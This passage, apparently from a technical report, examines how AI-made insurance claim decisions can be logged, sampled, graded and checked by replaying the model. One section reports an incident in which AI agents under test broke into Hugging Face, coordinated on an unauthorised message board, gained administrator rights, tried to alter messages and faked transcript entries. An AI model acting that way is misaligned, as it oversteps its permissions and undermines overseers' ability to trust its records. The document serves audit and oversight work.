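None of these anchors can reveal a decision that the insurer never logged. A gap in the numbering shows that somebody removed a record, but a refusal that bypassed the recording program never had a number, so it leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their design does not aim for completeness, and that nobody can tell from the log that an event is missing from within a batch. As future work, they suggest running the gateway, the program through which every action passes, on hardware that proves which software it is running. An operator would then find it harder to switch off the recording unnoticed.

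Certificate Transparency deals with this problem by letting browsers refuse any certificate without a signed timestamp from a log, which makes unlogged certificates useless to the customers who buy them. An insurance regulator could similarly rule that a refusal of a claim has no effect without a receipt from an outside log. Claimants would need no technical knowledge to benefit, because they could see whether the refusal letter had a receipt.

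The insurer can also record decisions at two independent points. The claims application could write the full record, while the gateway between it and the model writes an identifier and a hash. The gateway's entry would take about 50 bytes, or half a percent of the 10 kB record. If a decision appears in only one set of records, there is a fault in the other.

Comparing the two sets can also help estimate how many decisions both points missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They tag one catch, put it back, and see what share of a second catch has tags. Suppose that on 10 March the application wrote 98,000 records and the gateway 99,000, with 97,500 decisions in both. Then 500 decisions appear only in the application's records and 1,500 only in the gateway's, for a total of 99,500 known decisions.

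Of the 99,000 decisions in the gateway's records, the application recorded 97,500, or 98.5%. If the application's faults have nothing to do with the gateway's, it should also have recorded 98.5% of the decisions that the gateway missed. It has 500 of those, so the gateway must have missed about 500 ÷ 0.985 = 508, and about 8 of them appear in neither set. The same result comes from a short formula:

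missed by both ≈ (only in the application × only in the gateway) ÷ in both = 500 × 1,500 ÷ 97,500 ≈ 7.7

The standard error is about 3, so a true figure of 3 or 13 would be no surprise.

The assumption of independence matters much more than the standard error. Suppose both points send their records over the same network, and it fails for ten minutes while the assistant goes on working. Almost 700 decisions would be missing from both sets, but the estimate would stay near 8. If an employee refused claims through a private account with the model's provider, that would not change the estimate either. Shared faults and deliberate concealment both make the estimate too low.

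Poor matching makes the estimate too high. If the software failed to recognise 1,000 of the 97,500 pairs as the same decision, the formula would give 1,500 × 2,500 ÷ 96,500, or about 39.

An outside count can check the assumption of independent faults. If every decision produces a letter and the post room sent 100,000 letters that day, then 500 decisions are missing from both sets rather than the 8 expected if the faults were independent, so the assumption is clearly wrong. If the insurer rents the model, the provider may also have a count, because it bills the insurer by usage.

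### Outsiders working from a company's records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had coordinated the attack on a message board they had set up without permission. OpenAI let three outsiders examine its records: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they received and what they could not check.

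The researchers received about 1.2 million entries from the message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI at first supplied only about 285 transcripts. It added an overlapping set of 1,196 after the researchers pointed out that the data was incomplete.

The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers saw no sign of redaction, but they had no separate copy to compare. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed them and tested the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. They also estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained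 entries that the agents had faked, all in small and obvious experiments.

To test whether their set of transcripts was complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because most transcripts had small gaps, the set covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This check resembles the comparison between application and gateway, but the board and the transcripts were not independent sources. OpenAI had selected the 1,196 transcripts by searching for the board's address, so an agent that communicated only by other means could be missing from both. Wijk and colleagues found communication elsewhere but believe it was a small share.

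The researchers also could not rule out that agents had altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. According to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster that ran the board's software by 19 July. The researchers saw agents try to edit and delete messages but never saw an attempt succeed, and they thought it unlikely that anything important had changed. If somebody outside OpenAI had held a root of the board's entries from the evening of 13 July, when the period under investigation ended, they could have checked whether anyone had altered those entries in the week before the copy.

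## Choosing which decisions to keep and which to review

Wijk and colleagues judged how well OpenAI's transcripts covered more than 70,000 messages by looking up 100 of them at random. The insurer's reviewers have to sample in much the same way. If a person needs ten minutes to check one decision, checking a day's 100,000 would take about 16,700 hours, or some 2,100 people working eight hours each. Checking a random 1,000 would take 21 people.

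That limits how much people can read, but it is no reason to limit what the insurer keeps. Keeping only 1% of its decisions would cut the day's text from 1 GB to 10 MB, but it would save just a few dollars a month and leave 99% of claimants who appeal without a record. The insurer learns as much about its error rate if people read 1% of a complete store as it would if they read a store containing only that 1%. Even a sample as large as the 20 million conversations in the ChatGPT litigation doesn't help a user whose conversation is outside it.

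Sampling, the practice of discarding most records, comes from monitoring very busy systems. *Sampling*, a page in the documentation for the open monitoring standard OpenTelemetry, suggests considering it at 1,000 or more traces (records of a request's path through the software) a second. It advises against sampling for some systems, including those that produce only tens of small traces a second and those whose regulators forbid dropping data. The insurer makes 1.2 decisions a second. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* recommends no sampling for calls to language models and agents.

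### How many decisions to read

Suppose a share p of all decisions has some fault. One random draw misses the faulty ones with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1%, this first reaches 95% at 2,995 draws.

| Share of decisions with the fault | Faulty decisions a day | Draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance of seeing one in 1,000 draws |
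|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 29,956 | 9.5% |

The formula allows the same decision to be drawn twice. Software that never repeats a draw needs slightly fewer draws, but the difference only matters when the sample is a large part of the whole. For the last row, such software would need about 26,000 draws.

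If reviewers find no faults in a sample of 2,995 decisions, they can have 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 0.1%, but they can't conclude that it is zero. The 95% means that if the rate were 0.1% or more, a sample of this size would have no faults at most 5% of the time. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of decisions sampled, so 1,000 decisions with no faults put it at 0.3%, which could still mean almost 300 wrong decisions a day.

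The limit also applies only to faults that the reviewers can recognise. If the insurer's software had cut off the sentence saying when the pipe burst, and the record held only the shortened text, a careful reviewer would mark the refusal as correct.

The total number of decisions hardly affects how large a sample the insurer needs. A clean sample of 1,000 gives nearly the same upper limit on the error rate whether it comes from one day's 100,000 decisions or a year's 36.5 million. But if one decision in 200 concerns a claimant over 80, a random 1,000 will include about five such decisions, far too few to tell whether the assistant treats these claimants worse. The insurer would have to draw a separate sample from that group.

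### Eight files, then thirty

Reviews of health insurers in the United States have long used much smaller samples. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which accredits the insurers, checks files of refused treatments to see, for instance, whether a suitably qualified person made the decision in time. *An Explanation of the “8 and 30” File Sampling Procedure* (Valente, 2001) describes the method, which NCQA developed in 1996. Surveyors first read eight files. If all eight comply, the insurer gets a high rating. If any fails, the surveyors read 22 more and rate the insurer on all 30. A high rating means 90% to 100% compliance, a medium rating means 60% to 89%, and a low rating means anything less.

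An insurer that handles only 60% of its files properly has a 1.7% chance of passing the first stage (0.6⁸), so eight files are enough to tell good insurers from very bad ones. But an insurer that handles 80% properly, and deserves a medium rating, has a 17% chance of passing all eight and getting a high rating. Valente acknowledges this. The procedure, which NCQA's *Latest News* page still lists among its resources, suits questions such as whether staff follow a rule at all. It would be a poor way to measure the claims assistant, because if 1% of the assistant's refusals were wrong, 30 files would contain no wrong refusal 74% of the time.

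Until 2001, NCQA surveyors picked a random date and took that day's first file in alphabetical order. If the files were ordered by surname, patients with names late in the alphabet would almost never have been selected, and any insurer that knew the method could have taken special care with names early in the alphabet. NCQA replaced this with a random choice among the day's files.

### Ways of drawing the sample

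In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of being included, called its inclusion probability. Drawing the sample is easy at the end of the day, when the software has a complete list. If a program has to choose while decisions are still coming in and the total is unknown, it can use reservoir sampling. For a sample of 1,000, it keeps the first 1,000 decisions. It then accepts the 1,001st with probability 1,000/1,001, the 1,002nd with probability 1,000/1,002, and so on. Each accepted decision replaces a randomly chosen member of the sample.

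Reservoir sampling gives every decision the same chance of being in the final sample. If the program keeps 1,000 of a day's 100,000 decisions, the 50,000th enters the sample with a probability of 1,000/50,000, or 2%. It then has a 50% chance of staying there through the remaining 50,000 decisions, so its overall chance is 1%. The first decision is certain to enter but faces more chances of being replaced, so its overall chance is also 1%. The drawback for evidence is that the program discards records as it runs, so nobody can check afterwards whether an embarrassing refusal was removed by chance or on purpose.

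Stratified sampling divides the decisions into groups and samples each group at its own rate. The insurer might want people to read every refusal of a large claim, because an error there does the most harm, but only 1% of the other decisions. Suppose that on one day they find 50 errors among the large refusals and two in the 1% sample of the others.

| Group | Decisions | Kept and read | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
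|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large refusals | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| All other decisions | 95,000 | 950 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,950 | 52 | | 250 |

Each decision's weight is one divided by its inclusion probability. Each of the 950 decisions represents 100 like it, so the two errors found among them represent about 200. Adding the other 50 errors brings the day's total to about 250, or 0.25%. Someone who ignored the weights would divide 52 by 5,950 and report 0.87%, more than three times the weighted estimate.

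The estimate of 250 is imprecise because most of it is extrapolated from two errors. With so few, the true number among the 95,000 could plausibly be from about 25 to 720. If the insurer only wanted the overall rate, it would do better to read about 600 of the large refusals and 5,350 of the others. That takes the same work and would cut the standard error from about 140 errors to about 60. Reading all the large refusals is still sensible if the insurer wants to correct any that are wrong.

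Reviewers can't weight sampled decisions correctly unless the sampling rate is recorded. If the insurer raised its rate from 1% to 5% at noon, a reviewer who didn't know this would give the afternoon's errors five times too much weight. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* addresses this by storing the sampling threshold with each record, so that a program can compute the record's weight, called the "adjusted count". A record with a 25% chance of selection counts as four. The insurer should also store the threshold, which would add a few bytes to each record.

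Trigger-based sampling picks decisions that meet some condition, such as a complaint from the claimant, a database timeout, or the word "gradual" being barely more probable than "sudden". It finds more faults per hour of reading than a random draw, but only the kinds of fault that somebody thought of, and complaints come only from people who know how to complain. The share of errors in such a sample also does not measure the overall error rate. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs American public health insurance for older people, audits the private companies that administer part of it using what its *Routine Program Audit Process Overview* (2025) calls targeted samples. These can show that a company broke a rule, but not how often.

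An operator can combine triggers with random sampling. If the insurer reviews every decision that meets a trigger and a random 1% of the rest, each reviewed decision in the first group gets a weight of 1 and each in the second a weight of 100, as with the large refusals. The random sample also shows what the triggers miss.

### Choosing before or after the outcome

Software can decide whether to keep a request's data when the request starts (head sampling) or after it is complete (tail sampling). OpenTelemetry describes head sampling as simple and efficient, but the software can't yet know how the request will end, so the insurer couldn't use it to keep all refusals. It could with tail sampling, but the software must hold all the data until it decides, which can take dozens or even hundreds of computers for large systems. The insurer would have to hold 1 GB a day.

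A single decision may pass through several programs, such as the claims application, the database and the letter writer. If each of three programs independently kept 1% of its records, all three records would survive for only one decision in a million. Under OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* specification, all the programs compare the same random value with their thresholds, so programs with equal thresholds keep records of the same requests. The value can come from the last seven bytes of the request's identifier.

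Head sampling by identifier works well for finding faults, but it's unsafe when the operator may want to hide something, because whoever generates the identifier also determines whether the decision enters the sample. An insurer could replace any identifier that would select an awkward refusal. If 1% of decisions are sampled, the second identifier would nearly always keep the refusal out. An insurer that knows at the start which claims a reviewer will see can also send those claims to a better model.

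### Fixing the records before drawing the number

Both problems disappear if the insurer has to commit itself to the day's records before anyone knows which ones the reviewer will want. The procedure could work like this:

1. After midnight, the insurer sends the regulator the Merkle root of the day's log and the number of records.
2. In the morning, the regulator draws a long random seed by a method neither side can control.
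3. A published program turns the seed into 1,000 record numbers. It can hash the seed together with 1, then with 2 and so on, and take the remainder when it divides each hash by 100,000. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same list.
4. The insurer hands over those records with their proofs of inclusion, and the regulator checks them against the root.

If the insurer can't produce a record, the regulator should count that as a failure. Otherwise the insurer could lose the records it didn't want to show.

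American election officials use the same order of steps when they check machine counts against paper ballots. The 2020 text of the Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 434-261-116* required counties to submit a hashed ballot manifest, a list of the stored ballots, by 5 p.m. on the sixth day after the election. On the seventh day, officials rolled a ten-sided die in a public meeting to produce a seed of at least 20 digits. A 2022 version keeps this order but no longer mentions the hash among the items counties must submit. In Colorado, counties hash and upload their ballot lists and vote records even in practice runs, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024). Officials rolled 20 dice in public for the state's 2025 audit, as the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) reports.

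Suppose someone at the insurer alters 100 of the day's 100,000 records after the root has gone out. Each draw has a 0.1% chance of hitting one of them, so 1,000 draws catch at least one about 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If this happened five days running, the chance would exceed 99%. But if someone altered only the water-damage refusal, 1,000 draws would have a 1% chance of hitting it. Random checks deter routine tampering but do little to protect a single claimant, so she needs the right to have her own record opened and checked against the root when she appeals.

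Records altered before the insurer sent the root will pass this check. To find them, the regulator could ask the 1,000 customers for the letters they received, or compare the records with the gateway's hashes.

The insurer must keep every record in full until the regulator has drawn its sample and received the chosen records. If the insurer had already discarded 99% of the day's texts, nearly every record drawn would be missing. Keeping them all takes about 1 GB of storage if the regulator draws daily and about 30 GB if it draws monthly. Once the regulator has its sample, the insurer could delete the rest without harming this audit, but this would also delete the records of people who have not yet appealed.

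### Who makes the list

Even a random sample is unfair if the list it is drawn from is incomplete. CMS asks companies for the full list of cases, which it calls a universe, within 15 business days, then checks entries against the company's live systems by video link before it tests the sample cases. For coverage decisions, appeals and complaints, CMS's *Program Audit Protocol and Data Request* (2020) requires checking ten cases from each of six lists. A company gets at most three attempts to supply an accurate list. If the third fails, CMS cites the company for invalid data on every point that the auditors could not test. Companies don't choose the sample in accreditation reviews either. Under a policy update from NCQA (2022), the organisation submits its complete list of files and NCQA randomly selects 40, including ten spares.

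Under the 2020 protocol, CMS told the company which 60 cases it had chosen about an hour before the video session, which left little time to tidy the files. In 2025, CMS tried out audit desk reviews, in which companies send in documents before the discussion. CMS's *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* says that companies had more time to gather documents and that the discussions were more focused. Companies could also use that extra time to tidy the documents. This would matter much less if they had to commit to their records beforehand, because late changes would show.

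Staff can be tempted to alter records before an audit. NCQA's *Proposed Standards Updates to 2025 Accreditation Programs* (2023) would have organisations audit their own refusal files each year for improperly changed dates. In its fictional model report, 15 of 50 files have false dates of receipt and notification. A staff member had changed them all on one day, a week before a state audit, after pressure from management to pass.

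The proposed sample is 5% of the files or 50 files, whichever is less. A sample of 50 would almost certainly reveal widespread tampering, but the chance of it including an altered file would be 39% if staff had altered one file in a hundred, and 5% if they had altered one in a thousand. The organisation also draws the sample itself, so the audit is more useful to honest managers than to an outsider who doubts them.

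### Having a model read all of them

A language model could grade all 100,000 decisions overnight, and many developers already grade AI output this way. They often report the grader's pass rate as the share of correct answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that this figure is biased unless the grader is perfect. They apply a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests.

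The correction needs two properties of the grader. Its sensitivity is the share of correct decisions that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong decisions that it rejects. People estimate both by judging some of the same decisions themselves. Then

true share correct = (share passed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the assistant gets 98% of its decisions right, and the grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. Out of 100,000 decisions, the grader passes 93,100 of the 98,000 correct ones and 400 of the 2,000 wrong ones. Its pass rate of 93.5% suggests an error rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. The formula gives (0.935 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.735 ÷ 0.75 = 98%, which matches the assistant's true accuracy.

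But small mistakes about the grader can change the result a lot. If the reviewers had estimated its sensitivity as 96%, the formula would give an error rate of 3.3% instead of 2%. If they had estimated 93%, it would give an accuracy of 100.7%, which is impossible. In one of their illustrations, Lee and colleagues need about 200 human-labelled cases to get an interval less than ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide may be good enough for comparing chatbots, but it is too wide for measuring an error rate of 2%.

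The insurer has better ways to use the grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also examines PPI++, a method that starts with an estimate based on human verdicts on a sample. If the grader passes a smaller share of the whole day's decisions than of the sample, the sample was probably a little too easy, and PPI++ lowers the estimate by a fraction of the difference.

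The grader can also sort the decisions before people read them. In the example, it flags 6,500 decisions, of which 1,600 are wrong. People who read flagged decisions would find an error in about one in four, compared with one in 50 in a random sample. They also need to read some of the unflagged decisions, which contain the other 400 errors, and weight the two groups as before. For 2,000 decisions read by people, the calculated margins of error are as follows.

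| How the insurer uses 2,000 human verdicts | 95% margin around an error rate of 2% |
|---|---|
| To correct the grader's score with the formula | ±1.3 percentage points |
| As a plain random sample, without the grader | ±0.61 |
| As a random sample, adjusted with PPI++ | ±0.56 |
| On 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged decisions, weighted | ±0.41 |

With this grader and so few errors, correcting the grader's score is therefore worse than not using a grader at all. (Lee and colleagues map the conditions in which the formula does better.) The best use of the grader is to sort decisions into groups. This is also the safest use, because a bad grader would only make the estimate less precise. The weights come from the number of decisions in each group, so nobody has to know how accurate the grader is.

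Fiedler gives another reason to be cautious with the formula, which divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This quantity, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. When J is small, the division magnifies every mistake. Fiedler had two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer questions from the MMLU-Pro test, and had two others grade the answers. On the biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.53 for Qwen's answers but only 0.18 for Gemma's, and the other had 0.38 for Qwen's and 0.09 for Gemma's. A grader that is fairly good at checking one model may therefore be almost worthless for another.

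This matters when a developer tests a grader against human verdicts on one model and reuses the result for the next. In Fiedler's study, one such comparison ranked the better model as the worse one, with high apparent confidence. Larger graders would presumably make fewer mistakes, but the insurer would need new human verdicts to find out. If it replaced its claims model in June, the figures from March could lead it to report an improvement when the error rate had risen.

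### Rebuilding one case

People can review a sampled decision only if its record is usable, and the insurer may not know whether it is until someone asks for it. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* proposes a regular exercise in which a team must rebuild one recent case from stored records within a set time. The article suggests starting with 72 hours for some kinds of work and adjusting the limit to the risk.

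The team must produce a short file that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end. For the water-damage refusal, most of the file would come directly from the decision record. The team would add who approved changes to the model, instructions and settings, who was responsible for reviewing the case, what checks they made, and anything the insurer changed afterwards.

The Regulatory Review treats a missing piece in the drill as a sign of a weak control, not proof of wrongdoing. The insurer would name someone to fix the gap and then repeat the test. A company with excellent written policies can fail, for example because one department keeps the prompts, another keeps the letters, and nothing connects the two.

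Someone other than the insurer should pick the case at random, since the insurer's staff would naturally pick a tidy one. The regulator could use the same dice as for the larger sample. Testing one case at a time mostly reveals common problems. If a fifth of the records were impossible to rebuild, a single drill would have a 20% chance of finding one, and 12 monthly drills would have a 93% chance. If the problem affected only 1% of records, a year of drills would have an 11% chance of finding it.

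A recent case is also easy because the engineer who wrote the instructions still works there, the links still lead to the right documents, and nobody has moved the database. The claimant appealed after eight months, so at least some drills should use cases that old.

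## Checking a kept output by running the model again

A reviewer who has the full file on the water-damage refusal can check it for consistency with a replay, which means running the recorded input through the recorded model again and comparing the result with the stored letter. If the two agree closely enough, the letter plausibly came from the recorded model, input and settings. If the insurer had used a cheaper model than the one it recorded, or had left a line out of the recorded instructions, the replay would probably show a mismatch.

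A match doesn't show that the refusal was right or that the letter gave the real reason, because a perfect replay repeats any mistake in the instructions and any misleading explanation. If the insurer ran the claim with 20 seeds in March and kept only a run that ended in a refusal, that run would match too.

### Why identical requests give different results

A computer stores most of a model's numbers with only a few significant digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

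A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides each sum among the processor's cores in whichever way is fastest. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If the batch contains one request, two cores may each add a pair, giving (a + b) + (c + d). If it contains four requests, there is enough work for each core to do whole sums, and the order becomes a + b + c + d. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) also gives varying batch sizes as the largest cause of differing outputs.

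The wording of a claimant's letter can therefore depend on how busy the server was, because that affects the size of the batch, but it does not depend on what other users wrote. In principle, a reviewer could recreate the March arithmetic by resending the same set of requests, but would need everyone else's requests from that moment.

The differences are tiny, and most of the time the model still picks the same token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server receiving six requests a second, generating 512 tokens for each. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some outputs matched throughout. But after the first different token, most pairs diverged almost at once, because each token depends on the ones before it.

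This makes a word-for-word comparison a poor test. In Thinking Machines' Feynman experiment, the most common text appeared in only 78 of the 1,000 runs. If an operator had stored that text, a rerun without any tampering would have matched it about 8% of the time.

Chips and software versions also affect the arithmetic. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan et al. (2025) studied the effect of numerical precision and suggested storing a model's weights in 16 bits but doing all the computation in 32. According to Zhao and colleagues, higher precision reduces the differences but does not remove them.

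### Servers that repeat themselves exactly

Thinking Machines solved the batch problem by keeping the order of additions the same for every batch size. All 1,000 runs then gave the same text. In a separate speed test, a small model took 42 seconds to write 1,000 short answers this way, compared with 26 seconds normally.

SGLang and vLLM, two popular programs for running language models, have adopted the method. Gond and colleagues found that it cut SGLang's output by 24% to 36%, depending on the workload. It also slows requests that don't need a repeatable answer. With 11 requests running together, SGLang produced 931 tokens a second in normal mode but 415 when one of the requests needed a repeatable answer.

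The LLM-42 system generates tokens in the usual way, then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size so the additions always happen in the same order. If a recomputed token differs, the server discards the tokens after it and continues from there. Users receive only checked tokens, and an operator can switch checking on for individual requests. When one request in 11 had checking switched on, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second. The speed tests used one model with 8 billion weights and 4,096 requests per setting.

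CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues presented in August 2026, keeps the batch size constant instead. The server processes each prompt separately, then generates output in batches of 256 places, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. On three large models, it produced 15% to 324% more output than vLLM's fixed-order mode. The researchers tested repeatability on a much smaller scale, running 32 prompts per model alone and then together, with at most eight tokens of output. All the outputs matched, but a difference may take hundreds of tokens to appear, and a refusal letter has 500. Zhao and colleagues also argue mathematically that the outputs must be identical, but their argument depends on assumptions about the underlying software.

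The insurer would need exact repetition for every claim, not only refusals, because nobody knows the outcome when a request starts. The two studies disagree about LLM-42's speed. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's fixed-order mode in all but one of eight workloads, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than vLLM's fixed-order mode. The choice of model may explain part of the difference. In their tests, LLM-42 discarded 18% of its first-draft tokens with one Qwen model and 45% with another. CoRun can be slow when much of the batch is empty. The insurer makes only 1.2 decisions a second, which would leave most of the 256 places empty. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than the fixed-order mode once the batch had more than 64 places. The insurer could choose a smaller batch, but requests would then have to queue at busy times.

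CoRun's guarantee applies only if the model, settings, chips, software and the way work is divided among the chips all stay the same. If the insurer replaces its servers in the summer, it may not be able to reproduce the March letter exactly in November. A reviewer therefore also needs a test that tolerates small differences.

### Scoring the recorded letter token by token

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, propose such a test, called Token-DiFR. The reviewer's copy of the model never writes its own letter, so the two texts cannot drift apart. The test works like this:

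1. In March, the insurer's software writes the letter with a known seed and records it. For each token, it computes a random amount from the seed for every candidate, adds that amount (multiplied by the temperature) to the model's score for the candidate, and takes the highest total.
2. In November, the reviewer feeds the recorded input and the complete letter into a trusted copy of the model. A single pass gives the model's scores at every position, each based on the words that actually came before it.
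3. The reviewer computes the same random amounts from the seed and adds them to the scores.
4. At each position, the reviewer subtracts the recorded token's total from the highest total. The result is the divergence, which is zero if the recorded token has the highest total.
5. The reviewer averages the divergences, capping very large ones, and compares the average with a threshold set in advance from honest runs.

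Suppose the temperature is 1 and the letter has got as far as "the damage was".

| Candidate | Model's score | Random amount | Total | Divergence if the letter has this word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradual | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| sudden | 4.1 | 1.1 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| covered | 3.5 | −0.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

Rounding could easily explain the word "sudden" in the letter, but "covered" would more likely be the result of another model, different instructions, a different seed or an edit. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98% of tokens matched exactly between the provider and the checker.

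If the insurer did not record the seed, the reviewer can still measure how improbable the letter's tokens are, on average, under the model. Detecting some faults this way takes five to ten times as much text as with the seed, and the test is easier to cheat. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a degraded model until its average matched that of the undegraded model. This simpler test then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the change.

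### How much text the test needs

Quantisation is a common way to run a model more cheaply. The operator stores the model's weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which may make the answers slightly worse. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether Token-DiFR could detect this and other changes in three open models, using 2,000 prompts with up to 512 output tokens each.

The results are reported as AUC, the area under a curve that plots true alarms against false ones. The AUC is the chance that the test gives a higher score to a random sample of text from the altered set-up than to one from the honest set-up. A test that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens.

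A test with an AUC this high can still raise too many false alarms. If the insurer checked 100,000 letters a day and 1% of the honest ones failed, it would get about 1,000 false alarms a day. The table therefore also shows the AUC when the false alarm rate is kept below 1%. The figures are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. In the last column, the operator makes a subtler saving by storing the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens (the KV cache) in 8 bits.

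| Output tokens | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, under 1% false alarms | 8-bit KV cache, under 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

One 500-token letter would usually be enough to identify a 4-bit model. Detecting the 8-bit cache reliably could take 10,000 tokens, or 20 letters, so the reviewer would learn that the insurer's system differed from its records but not whether it had differed for this claimant. On this model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was not detected even with 10,000 tokens when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips. A few thousand tokens were enough when the provider and the checker used the same kind of chip.

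The test is also weak at finding a single altered word, because one word has little effect on the average. Looking for the largest divergence instead can flag honest text when the chips differ. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, about one honest token in a thousand diverged by more than 4.0 when an A100 chip generated the text and an H200 checked it. If such tokens occurred at random, about 40% of honest 500-token letters would contain at least one. When H200s both generated and checked the text, about one token in a thousand diverged by more than just 0.01. The decision record should therefore also name the type of chip and the version of the serving software.

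In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried the test on five companies that sold access to the same small Llama model. They used a temperature of zero, which makes the seed unnecessary. Groq's answers were close to those of the full 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three companies' answers diverged more. For two of them, an older template with an older system prompt probably explained much of the difference. A high score shows that the set-up differed from the expected one, but not how it differed. An insurer whose record left out a line of the instructions could look much like one that had secretly switched models. The companies could also have passed the test by using a good model only for requests at temperature zero.

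### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

A checker needs far less text if the operator also saves data about the model's internal activations. Saving every activation would take gigabytes per decision, but two methods save only small fingerprints of them.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer once for every 32 new tokens. Rounding affects large numbers least. Between two runs of the same model, the exponent, a coarse measure of a number's size, matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest numbers but only about 91.5% of all 4,096.

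Storing each number with its position would take six bytes. TOPLOC instead stores a formula that gives the number at each position. For example, if the value is 3 at position 1 and 5 at position 2, the formula 2x + 1 gives both, and the software keeps only the 2 and the 1. For 128 numbers, the formula has 128 coefficients of two bytes each, and two more bytes bring the total to 258. Keeping the whole last layer for 32 tokens of the same model would take 262 kB. The reviewer runs the recorded text through the model, works out the original values from the formula, and accepts the record if the differences between the new and original values stay within set limits.

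Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in their tests, with no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues write that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantisation. When they trained a separate detector on the same kind of fingerprint, it did detect quantisation.

An alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the model's internal numbers for a token by a random table that both sides generate from a shared seed. This reduces thousands of numbers to a handful, say eight, while roughly preserving distances. If the reviewer's eight numbers are far from the recorded eight, the original numbers must have been far apart too. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation with an AUC of 0.9997, or 0.985 when false alarms were kept under 1%.

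The first two rows below show the smallest fingerprints that let Karvonen and colleagues detect an 8-bit KV cache almost perfectly (an AUC of at least 0.9999). The daily figures assume the insurer's 100,000 letters of 500 tokens each.

| Model and chips | Activation-DiFR, bytes per token | TOPLOC, bytes per token | Activation-DiFR per day | TOPLOC per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same chips | 0.375 | 0.75 | 19 MB | 38 MB |
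| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different chips | 30 | 54 | 1.5 GB | 2.7 GB |
| TOPLOC as published | – | 8 | – | 0.4 GB |

Even the largest of these costs little to store. But someone has to save the fingerprints when the model writes the letter, and if the insurer rents the model, only the provider can do that.

Matching fingerprints show that the model processed a text, but not that it wrote it. A claims handler could write the refusal themselves, run it through the right model, and save fingerprints that match perfectly. Under Token-DiFR, that letter would diverge at many tokens, because a person would not choose the words that the seed requires. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where confidence matters most.

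### When the provider has retired the model

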